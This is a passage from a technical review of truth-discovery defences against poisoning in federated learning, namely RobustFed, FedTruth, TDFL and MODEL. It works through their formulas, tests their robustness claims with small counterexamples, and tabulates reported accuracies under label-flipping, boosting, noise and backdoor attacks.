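Suppose the seven honest clients all have a reliability of 2.2 and the three attackers 2.6. The median is 2.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the server keeps clients between 2.02 and 2.38 and drops the attackers. It would also drop them if their reliability were 1.8. With two groups like these, the standard deviation is never more than half the gap between them, so the smaller group always falls outside the range. If the attackers were in the majority, the median would be an attacker's reliability and the server would drop the honest clients.

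The filter also removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. If reliabilities followed a normal distribution, about a third of the clients would fall outside the filter's range and be removed in every round. This barely reduced accuracy in the experiments (69.74% against 70.25% for FedAvg on CIFAR-10 without an attack) because with IID data the remaining clients have data similar to that of the removed ones. Accuracy would suffer more if the filter removed a hospital whose patients were unlike those at any other hospital.

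Under label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, RobustFed+ reached 80.38%, which is 66 points better than plain RobustFed but only 1.3 points better than FedAvg. Most of the improvement over RobustFed therefore came from undoing the damage the reliability weights had done.

### Using earlier rounds

RobustFed$_t$ gives the loop more evidence about each client. When the same clients take part in every round, the server computes four numbers from each client's parameters in earlier rounds: the average, the median, the number of large values and the number of small values. It adds these to the client's current update and treats them as the client's answers to extra questions. When participants change from round to round, it adds only the average and the median.

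Four extra numbers can matter even beside all the parameters of a neural network, because the paper's formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation of the clients' values, not the variance. Quantities on a larger scale therefore count for more. A count that varies by hundreds can weigh as much as 100,000 parameters that vary by thousandths. Tahmasebian and colleagues report that with this history, honest clients received higher reliabilities than attackers, with some fluctuation under label flipping.

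They repeated the experiments with ten clients drawn at random each round from a pool of 100, of whom 30 were malicious. By the hypergeometric formula, attackers make up at least half of those drawn in about 14% of rounds. The table gives the accuracy under label flipping in both settings.

| Rule | MNIST, fixed | Fashion-MNIST, fixed | CIFAR-10, fixed | MNIST, drawn | Fashion-MNIST, drawn | CIFAR-10, drawn |
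|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.58 | 79.05 | 51.37 | 10.28 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Median | 97.80 | 77.58 | 41.34 | 94.63 | 68.23 | 35.00 |
| RobustFed | 11.40 | 14.55 | 10.00 | 12.16 | 11.35 | 11.56 |
| RobustFed+ | 95.56 | 80.38 | 52.34 | 94.99 | 70.93 | 57.73 |
| RobustFed$_t$ | 96.34 | 83.52 | 51.10 | 95.23 | 78.24 | 55.53 |

The improved versions were most useful when the participants changed, and on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset. RobustFed+ beat the median by almost 23 points there when clients were drawn at random. On MNIST, the median was better with fixed clients and about equal with changing ones. Using history helped on Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

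The CIKM version adds a measure of robustness, defined as the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks divided by the accuracy without an attack. With fixed clients, RobustFed+ scored 0.75 on CIFAR-10, 0.88 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.96 on MNIST, while the median scored 0.58, 0.85 and 0.98. The experiments covered only IID data, so they don't show how either improvement treats honest clients with unusual data.

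### FedTruth's objections to RobustFed

Ebron and colleagues first posted FedTruth in November 2023 and revised it in 2025. They make two criticisms of RobustFed, both aimed at the formula that applies the reliabilities to the model:

$$w^{t+1}=w^t+\sum_k r_k^t\,\alpha_k\,\delta_k^{t+1},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s share of the training examples.

The first criticism is that the reliabilities come from round $t$ and the updates from round $t+1$, so a client could behave well in one round to earn a high weight and attack in the next. The printed formula allows this reading, but the superscripts may just be a mistake. RobustFed's algorithm refers to the same formula inside the loop that computes the reliabilities. Also, when the server draws ten clients from 100, on average only one in ten participants took part in the previous round, so most would have no earlier reliability to use.

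The other criticism is that the weights do not add up to one, so a large reliability can magnify an update. With $n$ clients holding equal amounts of data, the weights add up to the average reliability. Each reliability is $-\log p_k$, where the shares $p_k$ sum to one, so the average is at least $\log n$. The server therefore moves the model at least 2.3 times as far as a weighted average would with ten clients, and at least 4.6 times as far with 100. RobustFed's clean accuracy matches FedAvg's, so either the longer steps did not hurt training or the code normalised the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the problem, and RobustFed already does this when it estimates the truth.

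FedTruth computes the weights and the new model from the same updates, always normalises, and keeps every client in the average. Ebron and colleagues argue that when data are non-IID, a server cannot tell whether an outlier is malicious or has rare and useful data, so they prefer to reduce the weight of outliers rather than remove them.

### The general formula

FedTruth replaces the logarithm in CRH with a coefficient function $g$ that the server can choose:

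$$\min_{\hat\delta,\,p}\ \sum_k g(p_k)\,d(\hat\delta,\delta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k p_k=1.$$

Each pass sets the score $p_k$ of client $k$ to that client's share of the total distance, gives the client the weight $g(p_k)/\sum_j g(p_j)$, and takes the weighted average as the new estimate. The function $g$ must be decreasing, so that more distant clients get less weight. Ebron and colleagues suggest $-\log p$, which gives the weights of CRH, and $1/p$, which gives inverse-distance weights. They found that 5 to 40 passes brought the estimate close to its final value.

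They state that any decreasing, differentiable $g$ guarantees convergence because each pass solves part of the minimisation problem. For $1/p$ the recipe doesn't solve it. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$-\frac{d_k}{p_k^2}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k\propto\sqrt{d_k},$$

whereas FedTruth uses $p_k\propto d_k$. Take two clients at distances 1 and 9. FedTruth's scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and the objective is $1/0.1+9/0.9=20$. Equal scores of 0.5 also give 20. The correct scores, 0.25 and 0.75, give 16. In general FedTruth's step leaves the objective exactly where equal scores would have put it.

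The mistake makes the defence stronger. With the correct scores and a weighted average, two colluding attackers among five clients would keep 4/13 (31%) of the weight, however long the loop ran. They keep 25% with logarithmic weights, and their share goes to zero with FedTruth's inverse-distance weights.

Squaring the distance in the objective corrects the mathematics without changing the algorithm. The best $p_k$ is then proportional to the unsquared distance, as in FedTruth, and the best estimate is the weighted average. Substituting these values of $p_k$ into the objective gives the square of the total distance, which is smallest at the geometric median. FedTruth with $1/p$ and Euclidean distance is therefore a sound algorithm for a slightly different problem from the one its paper states.

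The server can also run FedTruth separately on each layer of a neural network, in a version called FedTruth-layer. A client can then have a high weight in one layer and a low weight in another, which could help against an attack that alters only part of the model.

### The resilience theorem

Ebron and colleagues take the standard for their theorem about a minority of attackers from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. A rule $F$ is an $(f,\lambda)$-resilient averaging rule if, for any $n$ updates and any subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

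$$\Big\lVert F(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)-\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\Big\rVert\ \le\ \lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\lVert\delta_i-\delta_j\rVert.$$

The condition applies to every subset of that size, including the honest clients, whoever they are. If their updates nearly agree, the estimate must be close to the average of those updates, whatever the other $f$ clients send. According to the theorem, FedTruth meets the condition with $\lambda=1$ whenever $f<n/2$.

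The theorem is false with logarithmic weights, as the earlier example of an estimate stuck at $M/4$ shows. The error in the proof is to treat distances to all clients as distances within $S$. The stated reason is that $S$ is arbitrary, but when $S$ is the set of honest clients, the attackers are outside it.

Another problem is that the argument assumes only that the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and never uses the condition $f<n/2$. If it were valid, it would also show that the plain average is robust, which is false because a single client can move the plain average anywhere.

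With inverse-distance weights and Euclidean distance the theorem is closer to the truth. Run to convergence, this version finds the geometric median, which does stay near an honest majority, but the constant $\lambda=1$ is too small. Suppose there are $f$ attackers and $f+1$ honest clients, and every two honest clients are at distance 1 from each other. (Independent errors in many dimensions produce almost this arrangement.) The attackers all send one update, far away in a direction perpendicular to all the differences among the honest clients. The geometric median then lies at a distance $z$ from the honest average, where the honest clients' combined pull balances the attackers':

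$$(f+1)\frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+R^2}}=f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{fR}{\sqrt{2f+1}},$$

with $R=\sqrt{f/(2f+2)}$, the distance from each honest client to the honest average. For two attackers among five clients, $z$ is 0.52, and for five among 11 it is 0.97. For six among 13 it is 1.09, which breaks the stated bound, and for 50 among 101 it is 3.5. The same arrangement with four attackers among ten gives only 0.58, so the faulty constant matters little at the scale of FedTruth's experiments. The choice of $g$ matters much more.

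*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a more recent system that also alternates between two minimisation steps, but learns the aggregation weights jointly with the shared model's parameters. Its convergence theorem guarantees only that the weights and the model reach a neighbourhood of the best solution under attack. This claim is weaker than FedTruth's and more typical, because a minority of attackers can generally still shift the result a little.

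### Boosted updates and noise

Ebron and colleagues tested FedTruth with ten clients per round, up to four of them malicious, on the same three image datasets that Tahmasebian and colleagues had used for RobustFed. Unlike RobustFed's experiments, theirs used non-IID data, in which each client had a primary label that by default covered 80% of its images. They compared FedTruth with the usual robust rules, with FLTrust, which uses a validation set, and with FLAME, which clusters the updates to filter out suspicious ones, clips the rest and adds noise.

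In the boosting attack, malicious clients multiplied their updates by ten. On MNIST, three attackers had no visible effect on FedTruth but ruined FedAvg and the trimmed mean. Four attackers slowed FedTruth, FedTruth-layer and the median, though all three still reached 80% accuracy after 100 rounds. Four attackers did not affect Krum, FLAME or FLTrust, so on this test FedTruth was not the strongest of the defences that need no validation set.

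FedTruth did better on the harder datasets. With one attacker on Fashion-MNIST, Ebron and colleagues found that FedTruth and the median finished above 75%, while Krum, FLAME, FLTrust, the trimmed mean and FedTruth-layer all finished below 50%. Krum should tolerate one attacker in ten, so the uneven data probably caused some of the low accuracy. With two to four attackers the median failed as well, and one or both versions of FedTruth did best. On CIFAR-10, FedTruth exceeded 60% after 1,000 rounds with one attacker, and two or three attackers did not lower its accuracy. With three attackers, FLTrust reached about 50% and the median about 30%.

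The noise attack gave similar results. With three attackers on Fashion-MNIST, FedTruth, FedTruth-layer and FLTrust finished above 65%. The median, the trimmed mean and FedAvg finished between about 35% and 45%, and FLAME and Krum finished at 30%. When the attackers also boosted their noisy updates, FedTruth dropped to 40% between rounds 30 and 60 before recovering.

On MNIST, FedTruth matched FLTrust's accuracy under noise. Ebron and colleagues take this as a sign that FedTruth had found the true update. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than they suggest, because many different sequences of updates lead to an equally good classifier.

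### More and less uneven data

Ebron and colleagues also varied how uneven the data were, with three attackers boosting their updates on MNIST. Each client's primary label made up 10%, 50%, 80% or 95% of its images. MNIST has ten labels, so 10% is an even mixture, while at 95% nearly all of a client's images show the same digit.

The paper reports that both versions of FedTruth coped with every level of unevenness in the data, though more slowly as the unevenness increased, and reached top accuracy after 100 rounds. But elsewhere it says that in the 95% case accuracy drops and training slows, because some honest clients perform poorly with such one-sided data and lead FedTruth to a bad estimate. Only FLTrust did better in that case.

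Boosting by ten is a convenient attack for this kind of test because it puts the malicious updates far outside the honest ones, even when the honest ones are spread out. The results are weaker evidence of how well the defence works against attackers who stay within that spread.

### Backdoors and the choice of distance

FedTruth's backdoor experiments tested three attacks on MNIST, each with three attackers. In the distributed backdoor attack, the attackers divide the trigger pattern among themselves, and each trains on only its own piece. In the edge-case attack, they add rare but natural images with wrong labels, in this case handwritten digits from old Swedish church records. The last attack, named after projected gradient descent (PGD), used slightly altered images from a software library. Ebron and colleagues describe PGD attackers as repeatedly forcing their local models to stay close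 to the shared one. That would be a harder test for a defence based on distance, but altering the images doesn't by itself keep the models close.

Each attack also had two variants. In the boosted variant, the attacker multiplies its updates by 10/3. In the other, called constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains an honest model and a poisoned one, averages the two, and boosts the result.

Ebron and colleagues used cosine distance for these tests because it gave the best results in most of them. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two updates, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. The table compares the two distances by the model's accuracy under boosting and noise (higher is better) and by the attack's success rate for backdoors (lower is better).

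| Attack | Figure given | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted updates | Accuracy | about 100% | ineffective |
| Noise | Accuracy | above 90% | below 5% |
| Distributed backdoor | Attack success | 100% | below 5% |
| PGD | Attack success | near 100% | below 5% |
| PGD, boosted | Attack success | near 100% | below 5% |
| PGD, constrain-and-scale | Attack success | below 5% | below 5% |
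| Edge-case | Attack success | below 15% | below 15% |
| Edge-case, boosted | Attack success | 20% | 60% |
| Edge-case, constrain-and-scale | Attack success | about 60% | 30% |

Neither cosine nor Euclidean distance works against every attack. Cosine distance cannot detect boosting, because scaling up an update doesn't change its direction. An attacker whose update points in the right direction gets a high weight however large the update is, and the weighted average then includes it at full size. Euclidean distance detects boosted updates easily but misses many backdoors.

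FedTruth's good results on the two kinds of attack therefore come from different versions of it, and a server that doesn't know which attack is coming has to pick one. Ebron and colleagues tried an equal mixture of Euclidean and angular distance, but it reached only 60% accuracy against boosted updates, and the distributed backdoor succeeded every time. Clipping every update to a common length before using cosine distance would be a more natural way to cover both attacks. FLTrust does something similar when it rescales updates.

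Under the boosted edge-case attack, FedTruth with cosine distance also did worse than no defence. The backdoor worked on about 60% of the test images, compared with just over 25% under FedAvg and the median, and below 20% under Krum and FLTrust.

Some of the figures are uncertain. The full version of the paper reports that the edge-case attack with constrain-and-scale had a success rate below 10% against FedTruth in one comparison and 30% in another, though both used cosine distance. The shorter version reports good results for Euclidean distance against the distributed backdoor, but the full version reports a 100% success rate for that attack.

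### Running time

FedTruth takes little computing time. The table, from Ebron and colleagues, gives the average time in seconds the server took to combine one round of updates on MNIST.

| Rule | 10 clients | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.006 | 0.047 | 1.554 |
| Median | 0.041 | 0.173 | 2.849 |
| FLTrust | 0.033 | 0.313 | 3.468 |
| FedTruth | 0.107 | 0.518 | 4.903 |
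| FedTruth-layer | 0.777 | 3.498 | 29.88 |
| FLAME | 0.194 | 8.813 | 824.549 |
| Krum | 4.06 | 824.803 | 83,172.343 |

In each pass, FedTruth measures one distance per client, so it takes roughly ten times as long with ten times as many clients. Krum compares every pair of clients, so its running time grows with the number of pairs, which rises from 4,950 with 100 clients to 499,500 with 1,000. FLAME's running time grows almost as fast. With 1,000 clients, FLAME took nearly 14 minutes per round and Krum took 23 hours.

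However, Krum's times must depend heavily on the code. In another table in the full version, Ebron and colleagues give 0.075 seconds for Krum with ten clients on MNIST, which is about a fiftieth of the time above and less than FedTruth needed. FedTruth-layer is slower than FedTruth because it runs a separate loop for each layer. On the eight-layer MNIST network, it took about 34 passes in total, compared with five for FedTruth, and its accuracy and robustness were similar.

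Each round's weights take little computation, so the server can also keep them as a record of each client's behaviour. Ebron and colleagues suggest excluding clients with a poor record, but warn that this reduces the diversity of the training data. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024) uses FedTruth's estimated truth in scoring each client's contribution.

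## How do truth-discovery systems claim to withstand a malicious majority?

Two truth-discovery systems, TDFL and MODEL, filter out suspicious updates altogether. The TDFL paper claims that its system works even when half or more of the clients are malicious, and the MODEL paper claims that its system needs no assumption about the proportion of attackers. Both filters look for a group of similar updates and treat it as honest. This can defeat a malicious majority whose updates differ from one another, but not one that agrees on what to send.

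Xu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TDFL*, were the first to claim that a truth-discovery system could withstand a malicious majority without a validation set. They also describe TDFL as the first use of truth discovery against poisoning, which is doubtful because Tahmasebian and colleagues had posted RobustFed in 2021. They further call it the first scheme to resist both a high proportion of attackers and several kinds of attack without trusted data. That claim depends on the "several kinds" condition, because FoolsGold, the defence in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), already needed only one honest client, though it worked only against attackers whose updates resembled one another.

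### TDFL with an honest majority

TDFL has two modes. In the mode for an honest majority, the server filters the updates and then runs truth discovery on those that remain. Ebron and colleagues describe the filtering as FLAME-style clustering and clipping, and the truth discovery as plain CRH, which uses logarithmic weights. Clustering groups similar updates so that the server can drop the outliers. Clipping shortens any update longer than a set limit but keeps its direction.

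Clipping limits how far attackers can move the estimate by sending extreme updates, which logarithmic weights alone do not prevent. With three honest clients at one point and two colluding attackers at another, CRH's estimate settles a quarter of the way towards the attackers, however far away they are. Suppose the honest clients send 1, the attackers send −1,000, and the clustering step misses them. Without clipping, CRH's estimate would be about −249. If the server first clips every update to the median length, which is 1, the attackers' updates become −1 and the estimate is 0.5, so the model moves in the right direction but only half as far as the honest clients' updates would move it.

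The median length is a safe limit only while most clients are honest. If three of five clients were attackers, the median would be 1,000 and clipping would change nothing. Clustering has the same problem if the server keeps the largest cluster. According to *MUDGUARD* (2022), a model defended by FLAME can become no better than random guessing once half of the clients are malicious. A FLAME-style filter followed by CRH therefore can't support TDFL's claim to withstand a malicious majority, which depends on the other mode.

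### The maximum-clique filter

In its mode for a malicious majority, TDFL builds a graph with one node for each client. The server compares every pair of updates and joins two clients with an edge if their updates are similar enough. A clique is a set of clients in which every pair is joined. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) distinguishes a maximal clique, which no further node can join, from a maximum clique, which is the largest in the whole graph. TDFL keeps the clients in the maximum clique and discards the rest.

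The server has to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold. One option is to join two updates if the Euclidean distance between them is below a preset limit. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places TDFL among the defences that compare the directions of updates, which would suit a graph built on cosine similarity. It also explains that updates change in size as training proceeds, so a fixed distance limit that suits the first rounds may be far too loose or too tight later. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores the size of updates, but for the same reason it cannot detect boosting.

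*FedCut* (2022) uses continuous edge weights instead of a hard threshold. It gives the edge between updates $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ a weight of $\exp(-\lVert\delta_i-\delta_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to one for near-identical updates and close to zero for distant ones, and then looks for closely connected communities. Someone still has to choose the scale $\sigma$, which serves the same purpose as the threshold.

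Requiring every pair to be similar has an advantage over requiring only a connection. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on density-based clustering in which the attackers form a chain. The first sends something close to an honest update, the second something close to the first, and so on until the last is far away but still in the same cluster. A chain like this is not a clique, because its ends are too far apart to be joined. If a clique of $m$ clients contains an honest client $h$ and the distance threshold is $\tau$, then every other member is within $\tau$ of $h$, so

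$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in C}\delta_i-\delta_h\Big\rVert\ \le\ \frac{m-1}{m}\,\tau.$$

The attackers in such a clique can do only limited damage per round, whatever share of it they make up. But nothing ensures that the clique the server keeps contains any honest clients.

Finding a maximum clique is also computationally hard. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* notes that clique-finding is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every graph. TDFL cites Bron and Kerbosch's 1973 algorithm for listing all the cliques in a graph. A graph of ten clients has at most 36 maximal cliques, few enough to list quickly, but a graph of 100 can have about seven quadrillion. Graphs with a few clear groups are much easier than this worst case.

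### Seven clients, four of them malicious

Suppose seven clients are training a model with one parameter, and the server links two clients if their updates differ by less than 0.5. Clients A, B and C are honest, and the other four are attackers. In the first case, the attackers each push the parameter down by a different amount. In the second, they all send −10.

| Client or rule | Scattered attackers | Colluding attackers |
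|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C (honest) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| D (malicious) | −10 | −10 |
| E (malicious) | −20 | −10 |
| F (malicious) | −35 | −10 |
| G (malicious) | −54 | −10 |
| Average | −16.6 | −5.3 |
| Median | −10 | −10 |
| Average of the maximum clique | 1.0 | −10 |

The first graph has only three edges, A–B, A–C and B–C, so the honest clients form the maximum clique and each attacker is isolated. The filter keeps only those three of the seven clients, and the server gets the right answer. The median of all seven values is −10, which is an attacker's value. FedTruth with inverse-distance weights would give the same wrong answer, because on a line it finds the median.

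Krum, set to tolerate two attackers, would also choose client A, because it too looks for updates with close neighbours. This is probably why Krum did so well in the hospital experiment when ten of the 20 clients sent independent noise.

In this example, any threshold above 0.2 and below 11 gives the same clique. At 12, client D joins A, B and C, and the clique's average drops to −1.75.

In the second graph, D, E, F and G are all joined to one another, forming a clique of four. The honest clients form a clique of three, so the server discards all their updates. This result is worse than the plain average, which included the honest updates. The attackers don't have to send identical vectors, only vectors within the threshold of one another.

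The median works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients, while the clique filter works only if the largest group of attackers who agree with one another is smaller than the largest such group of honest clients. If 20 honest clients all send similar updates, the filter could withstand 80 attackers who each send independent noise. But if 21 of those attackers send the same update, the filter selects those 21.

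### Which attacks scatter

Independent noise is the best case for the filter. Two noise vectors with $d$ parameters and standard deviation $\sigma$ are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Tahmasebian and colleagues used a standard deviation of 20. With 100,000 parameters, this puts any two attackers almost 9,000 apart, so they have no edges between them.

Sign flipping, in which a client computes an honest update and sends its negative, is much worse for the filter, even if the attackers never communicate. For any two updates $a$ and $b$,

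$$\lVert(-a)-(-b)\rVert=\lVert a-b\rVert,$$

and their cosine similarity is also unchanged. If the attackers' data resemble the honest clients' data, the attackers' part of the graph looks like the honest part reflected in a mirror, and whichever side has more clients tends to have the larger clique. Label flipping by a common rule should produce much the same result, because the attackers are all training towards the same wrong answers.

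The effect of boosting depends on how similarity is measured. Multiplying honest-looking updates by ten also multiplies the Euclidean distances between them by ten, which can remove every edge between them. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the edges remain and the boosted updates can join the honest clique.

Xu and colleagues compared TDFL with five other aggregation rules under five types of classical poisoning attack on several datasets. They conclude that TDFL "achieves reasonable Byzantine-robustness", including when at least half of the clients are malicious. These results do not show that TDFL withstands an attacker who knows about the filter, since that attacker can have all its clients send the same vector.

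### Similarity as a sign of guilt

Other researchers have treated close similarity between clients as suspicious. FoolsGold gives a client less weight if its past updates are too similar to another client's, on the grounds that fake clients with a common goal behave more alike than real ones do. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* acknowledges that a single attacker avoids this penalty because no other client behaves like it.

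*FedGraph* (2026) applies the same idea to the fine-tuning of language models. It also compares updates against a similarity threshold, but it removes the group whose updates are most alike. Attackers with a shared objective produce very similar updates, while honest clients' updates differ because their texts do. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 caught more malicious clients and removed fewer honest ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the honest clients were the most alike.

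A rule of this kind would remove the three honest clients on the first graph above, but on the second it could remove the attackers that TDFL's filter keeps. Which rule is better depends on whether honest clients resemble one another more than attackers do. TDFL's filter assumes they do, which is reasonable for IID data and uncoordinated attackers.

Cliques are a more reliable sign of honesty when honest workers agree exactly. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, several workers process the same pieces of data, so honest workers return the same results and always form a clique. Federated clients train on different private data, so the server can rely only on approximate agreement.

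### How would the server know which mode to use?

Xu and colleagues define one mode of TDFL for when fewer than half of the clients are attackers and another for when half or more are. A server that knew the true share of attackers would already know a good deal about who they are. In practice, either an operator would have to choose the mode from outside knowledge, such as how easy it is to open an account, or the server would have to guess it from the updates.

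It is sometimes possible to guess which mode to use. If no group of similar updates contains more than half of the clients, as with the scattered attackers above, the clustering step has no majority to keep, so the clique filter is the natural choice. With the colluding attackers, the choice makes no difference because both modes keep D, E, F and G.

Always using the clique filter would be simpler, but it can choose the attackers' value even when they are a minority. Suppose four honest clients with non-IID data send 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and three colluding attackers each send −10. With the same threshold of 0.5, the filter joins each honest client only to its immediate neighbours, so the largest honest clique has two members and the attackers' clique has three. The filter therefore returns −10, while the median is 0, which is within the honest range. A threshold above 1.2 would fix this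 by joining all four honest clients, but the server would have to know how much honest clients differ to choose it.

### MODEL's metric and filter

Many defences require the server to state in advance how many attackers it expects, as a number $f$ in Krum or a share $\beta$ in the trimmed mean. If the server guesses too low, it lets malicious updates through, and if it guesses too high, it discards honest ones. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MODEL*, set out to remove this input, which they describe as a presupposed threshold such as "less than 33%" or "no more than 50%".

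MODEL evaluates the clients' models with a metric based on truth discovery, then uses clustering to decide which to remove. According to the EnCAgg paper by Zhang and colleagues, the clustering is K-means with two clusters, and the server treats the larger cluster as honest. MODEL also has an incentive mechanism meant to encourage honest participation.

K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each client to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its clients, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The data determine how many clients fall in each cluster, so the server doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

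The simplest metric based on truth discovery is a client's distance from the estimated truth. In the table's example of colluding attackers, inverse-distance weights give an estimated truth of −10, so the attackers score 0 and the honest clients score about 11. K-means separates the two groups perfectly, but the server then keeps the larger one, which is the attackers. Keeping the cluster closer to the estimated truth would also select the attackers.

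The scattered attackers cause a different failure. The estimated truth is again −10, so D scores 0, E scores 10, the honest clients score about 11, F scores 25 and G scores 44. The best division into two clusters separates F and G from the other five clients, so the server keeps D and E along with the honest clients, and the average is −5.4. The clique filter got 1.0 because its threshold left each attacker in a group of its own, whereas K-means has to put every client into one of two clusters.

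A method can work without an estimate of the attackers' share and still fail when that share is too large. MODEL can adapt to 10% or 40% malicious clients without a new setting, but a rule that keeps the larger cluster works only if the honest clients are in it. Zhang and colleagues state that such methods fail if attackers outnumber honest clients.

They also object that K-means makes two clusters even when nobody is attacking, so the server discards honest updates. This lowered accuracy only slightly in their experiments. Without an attack, DPFLA, a defence they describe as using the same rule as MODEL, reached 81.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.03% for plain averaging.

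### The larger cluster at 60% attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested DPFLA but not MODEL. They used 20 clients and limited the share attacking in any round to either 10% or 60%. Each attacker chose round by round whether to send a malicious update. The attacks were UA-FedRec, adapted from an attack on news recommendation, and LIE ("little is enough") and Min-Max, which both keep malicious updates close to honest ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

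| Attack | Rule | MNIST, 10% | MNIST, 60% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-FedRec | Plain averaging | 92.48 | 12.65 | 40.12 | 5.73 |
| UA-FedRec | DPFLA | 98.48 | 12.81 | 81.40 | 2.59 |
| LIE | Plain averaging | 97.42 | 88.79 | 37.07 | 16.84 |
| LIE | DPFLA | 97.44 | 77.55 | 39.53 | 17.07 |
| Min-Max | Plain averaging | 97.14 | 87.55 | 43.29 | 15.60 |
| Min-Max | DPFLA | 97.22 | 72.60 | 41.38 | 16.87 |

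Against UA-FedRec on CIFAR-10, DPFLA doubled the accuracy when 10% of the clients were malicious but was useless at 60%. On MNIST with 60% malicious clients, it did 11 points worse than plain averaging under LIE and 15 points worse under Min-Max. The filter probably threw out honest updates that would have diluted the attack, as in the seven-client example.

These results are evidence against the larger-cluster rule but only indirect evidence against MODEL, because its truth-discovery metric might separate the clients better than DPFLA's method does. But better separation would not change which cluster is larger. Wu and colleagues report that MODEL outperformed existing defences against attacks optimised to evade detection and that it works on non-IID data, but neither finding shows that it works when most clients are malicious.

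### What each system assumes about the attackers

| System | Assumed share of attackers | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| RobustFed | Less than half | Reliability weights, plus a filter in RobustFed+ |
| FedTruth | No more than half of each round's clients | Reliability weights |
| TDFL, first mode | Less than half | Clustering, clipping and reliability weights |
| TDFL, second mode | Half or more | Maximum-clique filter |
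| MODEL | Not fixed in advance | Truth-discovery metric and clustering filter |

Ebron and colleagues acknowledge that FedTruth relies on most clients being "reliable and diverse", and that an adversary with more than half of them can dominate the result. Their assumption applies to each round's participants, so it can fail if a round happens to select too many malicious clients. It also allows exactly half the participants to be malicious, which their resilience theorem excludes.

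Of the four systems, only TDFL is explicitly claimed to withstand a malicious majority, and that claim depends entirely on its clique filter. Its reliability weights are used in the mode for an honest majority, and inverse-distance weights would not have helped in the seven-client example either. In MODEL too, any protection against a malicious majority would have to come from the filter, because a truth estimated from the updates moves towards the attackers when they dominate.

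Ebron and colleagues suggest that clustering the updates before running FedTruth could help it against a malicious majority, though their experiments go up to only 40% malicious clients. Clustering would not show which clusters are malicious, so if the largest one consists of colluding attackers, FedTruth would estimate the truth from their updates alone.

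## When can an honest minority be recognised from the updates alone?

A server that sees only updates can recognise an honest minority if the attackers do not agree with one another. If the attackers form groups as large and as consistent as the honest group, the server cannot tell the groups apart with any weight formula, filter or clustering method. It can then at best return a short list of candidates that includes a good one.

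### Four camps of 25

Suppose 100 clients are training a model to read handwritten digits. The server knows that at least 25 are honest but not which ones. All the clients have similar pictures, and the 25 honest clients, camp A, label them correctly. The 75 attackers form three camps of 25. Camp B adds one to every label, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Camp C adds two and camp D adds three. Apart from the labels, the attackers follow the training procedure exactly.

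1. Each camp behaves as honest clients with other data would. Camp B's clients send the updates that honest clients would send if "4" were the right name for a picture of a 3, and they differ from one another about as much as the clients in camp A do.
2. Now swap the roles, so that camp B's labels are correct and the other three camps are attackers. The server receives the same 100 updates as before. The same is true if camp C or camp D is the honest one.
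3. A rule that sees only the updates must therefore give the same answer in all four situations.
4. The right answers in the four situations are far apart, so a single answer can be close to at most one of them. The rule is wrong in at least three situations out of four.

Making the rule random doesn't help. Its chances of success in the four situations add up to at most 100%, so in at least one of them it succeeds no more than 25% of the time, which is no better than picking a camp at random. A person who looked at the pictures would know at once that camp A is right, but a server with labelled pictures has a validation set and is no longer judging from the updates alone.

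*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) uses the same swap of roles in a proof about robust rules. Attackers who follow the protocol with inputs they chose look exactly like honest clients who have those inputs, so a rule must allow for both possibilities.

When exactly half of the clients are honest, the malicious half can form a second camp that the server cannot tell apart from the honest one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives an example in which the fake data has the same distribution as the real data except for a large shift, so nobody could say which is right. This argument fails once more than half of the clients are honest. Two separate camps cannot both contain a majority, so a server that knows most clients are honest can rule out the smaller camp.

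The methods from earlier sections do not handle the four camps well. If the camps are equally far from one another, truth discovery with inverse-distance weights converges to the plain average of all four, which is not the right update for any of them. TDFL's clique filter finds four cliques of about the same size, so which one is largest depends on chance.

This argument proves only that some attacks by 75 clients defeat every rule. Attackers who don't organise themselves this well may still lose.

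### Returning a list instead of one answer

Coding theorists faced the same problem in the 1950s. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces their solution to Elias and Wozencraft. When a message arrives with so many errors that it could have come from several originals, the decoder returns all of them instead of guessing. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea to machine learning in 2008 by using it for clustering, and Charikar and colleagues applied it to datasets that are mostly untrustworthy.

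In list-decodable learning, only a share $\alpha$ of the data is good, and the algorithm may return up to $m$ answers. It succeeds if at least one of them is within a chosen error of the truth, and it doesn't have to identify which one.

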